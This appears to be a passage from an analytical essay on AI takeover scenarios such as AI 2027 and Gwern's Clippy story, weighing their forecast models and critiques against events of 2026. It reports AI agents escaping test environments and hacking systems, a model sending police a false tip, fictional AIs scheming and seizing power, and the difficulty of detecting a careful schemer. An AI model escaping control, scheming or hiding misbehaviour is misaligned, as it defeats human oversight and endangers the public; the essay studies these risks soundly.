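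AI Futures Project recounts a similar objection by Steve Newman to the takeoff in *AI 2027*. The team's forecast is that AI will speed up research about 250-fold. Newman argued that nearly every part of the work would have to speed up by that much. If just 1% of it stayed at human speed, the whole could go at most 100 times as fast. For a 250-fold gain, the slow part would have to be below 0.4%. He expected at least one bottleneck to remain, and his argument doesn't depend on knowing which.

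The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher. By the later stages of the forecast, the AIs are better than the best human researchers at everything, so no tasks are left that only people can do. Greenblatt thought a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be very important, but much better judgement about which experiments to run might make the same computers more than 100 times as useful. This answers Newman's general point but leaves a large disagreement about how much the shortage of computing power would matter.

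### The opposite mistake

An author who tries to avoid far-fetched details can end up with a story that is too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A story without that event leaves out something that has about a 52% chance of happening within two years (1 − 0.97²⁴), and about an 84% chance over the five years from the start of *AI 2027* to the end of its race branch.

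If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most probable single story over two years is still the quiet one, in which no such event happens. It has a 48% chance, whereas a story in which the event happens only in the seventh month has a chance of 0.03 × 0.97²³ ≈ 1.5%. But there are 24 stories with one such event and many more with several, and together they have a 52% chance. Over a long enough period, the most likely story will therefore differ from a typical one, and an author can choose to write either.

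A reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative to AI Futures Project's scenario, with a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests pushing the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The team replied that if each shock had, say, a 30% chance, each was more likely not to happen, so the scenario left them all out, even though at least one probably would happen. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%, and the chance of all three, as in Yitzi's version, is under 3%. The most likely outcome is exactly one shock, at 44%, and neither story includes that outcome.

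Shocks like these mostly cause delays, so leaving them out makes the story too fast. The team gives this as part of the reason its median dates were later than its most likely year. A forecaster can honestly choose the likeliest event at every step and still arrive at a date that is too early more often than not.

Lifland told AXRP that perhaps the team should have "sampled more crazy things happening". That could mean drawing events at random according to their probabilities. He recognized that critics could then seize on any strange event that came up, and they would be right that it was very improbable. A single random draw would also give readers an arbitrary story, and they would need several draws to see what varied and what stayed the same.

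### The models behind the date

The AI 2027 website offers research supplements with graphs and simulations alongside the story. The most detailed criticism of them is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). Titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, studied the code behind the forecast of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

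One of the team's two models extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AIs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. The model starts in 2025 with 15 minutes at 80% success, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In the version that titotal criticizes most, each further doubling takes 10% less time than the last. An infinite number of doublings then takes only

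4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. To test this, a critic set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still predicted superhuman coders soon. Lifland's threshold was a horizon of ten working years. If a working year has 2,000 hours, the curve reaches that threshold in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from one of 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter.

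The team admitted it had built the curve in a "quick-and-dirty way", but said nobody should apply it to such a starting point, where neither the data nor the theory would support it. Lifland's theory is that general skills, such as noticing one's own mistakes, help with tasks of every length. Going from 100-year tasks to 500-year ones might therefore take fewer new skills than going from one minute to five. titotal doubted this because AIs learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Both arguments are plausible, but neither leads to a figure of 10%.

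The data also don't show when, or whether, a superhuman coder will arrive. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fit them, if one accepts plausible excuses for ignoring some points. On these curves, the superhuman coder arrives in anywhere from less than a year to about ten years, or never.

Other complaints concerned presentation. The team's second and preferred model appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but its code used the forecasters' own estimates instead. A graph the team shared widely came from neither model. Its caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%.

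Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments on titotal's critique. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologized for the graph, withdrew one argument and promised to make clearer where they had relied on judgement. They defended using judgement where data didn't exist, and said their forecast was "unfortunately" the best available. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it might. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of corrections to the model.

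titotal seems to be right that the models give little independent support for any particular year, since so much of the answer depends on numbers the forecasters chose. That doesn't make the year wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, was grateful for the substance of the critique but thought that in several places it demanded too close a match with past data. Most of titotal's own six curves reach a superhuman coder within about ten years, though titotal endorsed none of them.

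For readers, it matters more how much credibility the story gained from the models. titotal objected to presenting "shoddy toy models" as rigorous research and attaching them to a story that then went viral, but not to building such models or writing science fiction. One commenter took the authors' intuitions seriously, but said that graphs drawn to match those intuitions are a completely different kind of evidence from straightforwardly extending a trend. Another defended the models as a check that the team's views didn't contradict reasonable assumptions.

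Lifland considered adding a prominent disclaimer about the model's reliance on judgement. He hesitated because people unused to such forecasts might conclude that the model was useless, though he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. The disclaimer would have been accurate, since he later said that the models mainly served to explain an existing story.

Someone who had helped with *AI 2027* argued in the comments on Mowshowitz's analysis that few accessible works try as hard as it does to be compelling only if their claims are true. The published code and the bounties for finding errors support this, since they made titotal's critique possible. But most people who read the story were never going to check the code, and Alexander's lively prose would make a false forecast as enjoyable to read as a true one.

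### What readers took from it

Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks, and 166,000 watched a single podcast interview. Lifland put the response at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. He was pleased that some people who disagreed with the scenario still thought it worth reading. Much of this evidence comes from the team, including a round-up of reactions that Alexander wrote or co-wrote, according to *AI Futures blogging and AMA*. The round-up does give critics plenty of space.

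Many readers of AI 2027 focused on the year. Lifland said this happened more than the team had expected, partly because of the name. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword explaining that nobody knew exactly when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been only the most likely year.

The note didn't prevent some serious misreadings. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (January 2026), an article in the business magazine Inc., said Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs can't yet do all of the company's research by that date, and the killing happens in mid-2030, in only one of the endings.

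Several newspapers made a subtler mistake by comparing the team's old most likely year with a new median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the median falls after the most likely year, so the comparison exaggerates any delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. It had put the most likely year in the title and the median in a footnote, where some readers would miss it.

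The team invited well-informed sceptics to make bets, and found that most of their offers also depended mainly on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. One exception was Jan Kulveit's bet that *AI 2027* would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kulveit wins $100 if it does and pays $800 if it doesn't, which is a good bet only for someone at least 89% sure (800/900). This bet depends on the whole story, and Kulveit evidently thought that its long chain of specific events was very unlikely to prove as accurate as the earlier one had.

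When it published *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. Lifland was disappointed that so few good ones appeared, given how much attention *AI 2027* received. Readers could have argued about whether one company would lead, whether anybody would catch Agent-4, or who would sit on the committee. Those questions would matter just as much if the same events began in 2032.

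We have only impressions of how the story affected what people did. titotal saw people base life decisions on the forecast and considered this a mistake. Lifland believes that many readers rightly became more open to the possibility of rapid change, and that people who enter AI safety through the scenario probably understand the danger more clearly than those who enter it in other ways. Both could be right, since a vivid example can help readers understand a danger while also leading them to overestimate it.

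### Do two endings help?

The second ending helps with Lifland's worry that a single ending would make the team seem too certain. It also lets readers see what would have to go differently for people to survive.

But a second ending doesn't convey uncertainty about what the two endings share, including the date, the speed of the takeoff, the leading company, the theft and the misaligned AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared part has a 20% chance of being roughly right, and that if it is, the race ending is 70% likely and the slowdown ending 30%. The race ending then has a 14% chance overall and the slowdown ending 6%, which leaves an 80% chance of a future that appears in neither. A reader who takes the two endings for the full range of possibilities will give them 70% and 30%.

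The website's design may encourage this. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, compared the fork to a choose-your-own-adventure book, where readers are used to seeing every option on the page. Placing the fork at the vote also makes the vote look like the greatest uncertainty. A fork in early 2027, with AI research speeding up in one branch and stalling in the other, would have left a different impression. The foreword describes the scenario as "one of many possible futures", but readers are more likely to remember the two long endings than that phrase.

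Writing more scenarios helps with this but can mislead readers in another way. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, has five, ranging from a new AI winter (a period when progress and funding dry up) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them for their variety as well as their plausibility, so that policymakers could test whether a policy would work in all of them. Policymakers don't need to know how likely each scenario is to do that, but readers who want a forecast may assume that all five are equally likely because they appear side by side.

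*AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, combines a long scenario for Plan A with short scenarios for other plans. Kokotajlo explained in the comments on the project's announcement that he had given the short ones less detail and let them trail off without a definite outcome. Such sketches take far less work than a full second ending, and they don't imply that the writer knows how things would turn out. A few of them alongside *AI 2027*, perhaps of a market crash, a close race or a takeoff lasting ten years, would have reminded readers how much lay outside both of its endings.

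## How do these plots compare with what had happened by the end of 2026?

Of the three main stories, only *AI 2027* has dates to check, and its authors have graded it several times. Tegmark and Gwern didn't set their stories in a particular year, but some events in them have rough counterparts in 2026.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They graded 15 numerical predictions. Seven were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%.

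The individual grades vary widely. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. AI Futures Project gave two grades for growth in the length of coding task that AIs can complete. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the team's model, but at 0.66 times the pace in a graph the team had shared, which contained an error.

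Most of the descriptive predictions held up. AI agents for booking trips and ordering food arrived but attracted few users, while coding agents spread quickly. The team admitted that some of these predictions were easy, because its account of how companies train their models was already true when it published the scenario.

The takeoff in *AI 2027* begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 32. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after 32 months and end after 49, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved this estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

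By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an improvement on the earlier grade. Part of the improvement may be because the team had dropped the old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including a wrong one about SWE-bench.

The plot was less accurate about China. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI research under one company in mid-2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found no sign of this, though China's lag of about four months was close to the predicted six. It also judged that OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had weaker security than OpenBrain has at that point in the story, because they couldn't yet defend themselves against current AI agents. Stealing a model like Agent-2 therefore looks at least as easy as in the story, but the centralized Chinese project that would benefit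 most from the theft doesn't seem to exist.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Everything in *AI 2027* after 2026 depends on AIs making AI research much faster. METR looked for this effect at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

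The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. Still, OpenBrain doesn't let in a comparable group of outsiders until the slowdown ending. METR even disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

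Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. This fits METR's numbers if the effects of the different causes multiply, because 80% of a doubling is then 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.74. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

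| Update | Grade or new evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 65% of the scenario's pace | Takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Faster progress than expected | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | 70–90% of the scenario's pace | Fully automated coding in mid-2027 if the pace stays at 75% |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

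The April change comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The rows describe different milestones, so they don't show a single date moving. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AIs able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

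Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up in AI progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the lead looks smaller when measured against the speeds printed in the story. In the story, research on algorithms is going three times as fast by January 2027. That research accounts for about half of all progress, so overall progress is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 is roughly on schedule to reach that level. The five-month lead seems to depend on how the team converted its old figures.

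The team supported its new forecast with several simple extrapolations, most of which give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations don't independently confirm the forecast, because several of them use Anthropic's data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely accepted METR's findings but came to think that people were reading too much into them. METR studied the automation of AI research. Its evidence doesn't bear on the next step, from an excellent AI researcher to an AI that beats experts at everything, which many sceptics doubt because it may need data that only the outside world can supply. Tadepalli also suspected that more computing power for experiments explained part of the acceleration, since METR had mainly ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

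The strongest contrary numbers come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, *AI 2027* expected AIs to complete tasks over 110 times as long as those they completed at either company. In one of Naam's comparisons, a benchmark-based estimate of 26.7 hours is 133 and 177 times the companies' own task lengths, which works out to about 12 and 9 minutes for the companies.

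Most of this gap also appears in estimates based on METR's benchmark, which Naam found were 33 to 41 times too long, so *AI 2027* accounts for only the remaining factor of about three. The larger part of the gap is the difference between tidy test questions and ordinary, messy work, which matters for the plot because OpenBrain's AIs have to do the company's real research. Naam acknowledged that Anthropic might be far ahead of the two companies whose data he used.

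Forecasters in these years usually underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that forecasters with excellent records on geopolitics had underestimated it most. Experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated progress, and only slightly. *AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it was closer to the truth than forecasts that looked much more sober when it came out.

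### A race with several leaders

OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. AI Futures Project estimated the real lead in February 2026 at zero to two months. A reader replied that no company was really in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas.

The rankings of late 2026 support that reader. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several tests into an index. On October 28, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 59 points. Claude Opus 5.5 was still better at coding, and several models, including the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, did better on a test of office work. On November 18, its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put a newer Google model third, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and one point ahead of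 Carbon, which was therefore fourth at best.

Google had also been well behind. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that it had caught up with OpenAI at the end of September, with a model that scored 12 points more than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If small leads were already growing into large ones, as they do in *AI 2027*, catching up should have been harder.

However, the index only covers models that a company lets outsiders test, and OpenBrain's lead is in models it keeps to itself. If Anthropic's research really is going twice as fast as before and its competitors' isn't, a gap could be opening that the rankings don't yet show. Lifland had also argued that a close race might not stay close once a fast takeoff began.

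The rankings count more heavily against Tegmark's plot. The Omegas need several years without a rival, and a team that built Prometheus in 2026 would have had at least three companies close behind it. Those companies would also have been competing for the same paid online tasks.

### Who made the decisions?

In *AI 2027*, ten people vote on whether to keep using an AI called Agent-4. In 2026, a government department and a chief executive made real decisions of this kind, about 16 and 11 months before the date of the fictional vote. Neither had evidence of an AI as dangerous as Agent-4.

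On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described the episode that October in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The order fits the scenario's assumption that the executive branch can stop a leading company when Congress and the courts are too slow. But the models came back after only 19 days, on July 1, and withdrawing a model from customers doesn't by itself stop a company from using it for research, which is the kind of internal use the fictional committee votes on.

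Anthropic's decision was closer to the subject of the vote. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies needed to slow down. He added, "Progress will still seem fast." In a second essay on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

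Lifland (2026) welcomed the announcement in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, but estimated that the six-week delay, during which the company's other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, postponing fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

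Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same team's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and got a similar answer. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would gain about four months, but he had hoped for an extra year or two.

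Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Now he thought Anthropic had barely slowed down. He assumed for the sake of argument that a takeoff would take six more generations of Claude, in which case six waits would total just 12 weeks.

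Anthropic's measures resemble the compromise that OpenBrain's chief executive proposes in the race ending, which is to do more safety work while continuing at nearly full speed. They hardly count under the removal test, because the same capabilities would arrive only a few days sooner without the six-week delay. Either measure could matter more as a precedent if other companies or a government adopted something stricter.

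*AI 2027* also didn't predict how openly AI company employees would ask for a slowdown. In the scenario, OpenBrain pushes out employees who sympathize with AI safety, and one of those who remain has to leak a memo. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, because no company or country could easily slow down alone. OpenBrain's leaders give the same reason for continuing to use Agent-4, but the employees who signed the statement used that reason to argue for an agreement, which is closer to Plan A.

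### Agents that got out

In *AI 2027*, no AI tries to escape before the vote. In Gwern's story, a single escape by an AI called Clippy is enough for a takeover, and nobody discovers the escape until far too late. By the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, which is how the public learned of these escapes. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies.

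In October Anthropic also reported less dramatic incidents, after investigating what its models had done in tests and in internal use. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects news about AI forecasts, Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a government website. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. Letting the AI reach live websites was one of the two lapses that mattered most in Gwern's plot. Anthropic had made a mistake similar to MoogleBook's, but it could correct the mistake because its AI was much less capable than Clippy and because it looked at what the AI had done.

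The disclosed cases are a biased sample because an agent that escaped and covered its tracks wouldn't appear in any company's report. They can't show how often that has happened, but they do show that an agent can escape without taking over. Besides escaping, Clippy needed a secret flaw in Linux to spread as fast as it did.

In October 2026, security researchers found something similar to that flaw before attackers did. They used OpenAI and Google models to examine PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and discovered two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and according to TechTarget, the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK reported five days later that attackers had broken into a researcher's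 decoy servers, but that there was no sign of mass attacks.

This supports both sides of the argument about Clippy. Gwern was right that extremely common software still contains serious flaws that a capable AI can find, but in a world with many AIs, defenders have them too and may find the flaws first, as the rebuttal argued. The outcome seems to have depended on who looked first and how quickly website owners installed the fixes. In the story, Clippy has no such competition and uses its discovery within hours.

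### A flood of music with few listeners

The Omegas turn AI-made films into the most trusted media business in the world. Figures from the music service Deezer offer a partial test of the first step. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), Deezer reported receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up 1–3% of plays on the service. In 2025, up to 85% of the plays of AI-generated tracks were fraudulent. If that were still true, real listeners playing these tracks would account for as little as 0.15–0.45% of all plays.

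Making entertainment cheaply and in huge amounts isn't enough to win an audience. Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which shows how much power a distributor has over what people hear. The Omegas avoid this obstacle by owning the film site and hiding where the films come from, and they also have a better product.

The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if AI-made entertainment were clearly better than anything else and nobody knew its source. It does suggest that attention would be scarcer than Tegmark's revenue figures imply. The Omegas also need viewers to trust their news and vote accordingly, and music streams provide no evidence on whether viewers would.

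### What can a match show?

The stories resemble events through the end of 2026 only in their settings and early steps. No AI or small group has taken over the world, so the stages that decide the endings remain untested. Nobody knows whether an AI would scheme for months, whether it could hide this from experts looking for it, or whether governments would then give it power they couldn't take back.

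An early match is weaker evidence for a takeover the more often the same thing would happen in futures without one. Suppose someone gives a takeover a 10% chance, and thinks events like those of 2026 would occur in 80% of futures with a takeover and 40% of futures without one. After seeing those events, they should raise their estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.36) ≈ 18%. If the events were equally likely in both kinds of future, the estimate should stay at 10%. AI companies would race each other and use AI for research whether or not a takeover was coming, so those matches are fairly weak evidence about the ending.

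Each confirmed step makes the complete plot more likely. In a story with ten steps that each have an 80% chance, the probability of the whole plot rises from 11% to 33% once the first five have happened. But the remaining steps are the ones forecasters know least about. The team's revised forecasts of when AI will automate research don't make it any clearer whether alignment will succeed.

An absence of warning signs is also hard to interpret, because a well-behaved AI and a successful schemer would produce much the same record for a while. In the race ending of AI 2027, the warning signs disappear after OpenBrain retrains Agent-4, and the committee takes this as good news. Companies have caught some AIs doing things they shouldn't, but those incidents can't show what a more careful AI would do.

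Christiano's 2019 account described a slow loss of control. By November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. A year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against this forecast, because he called a takeover possible rather than certain.
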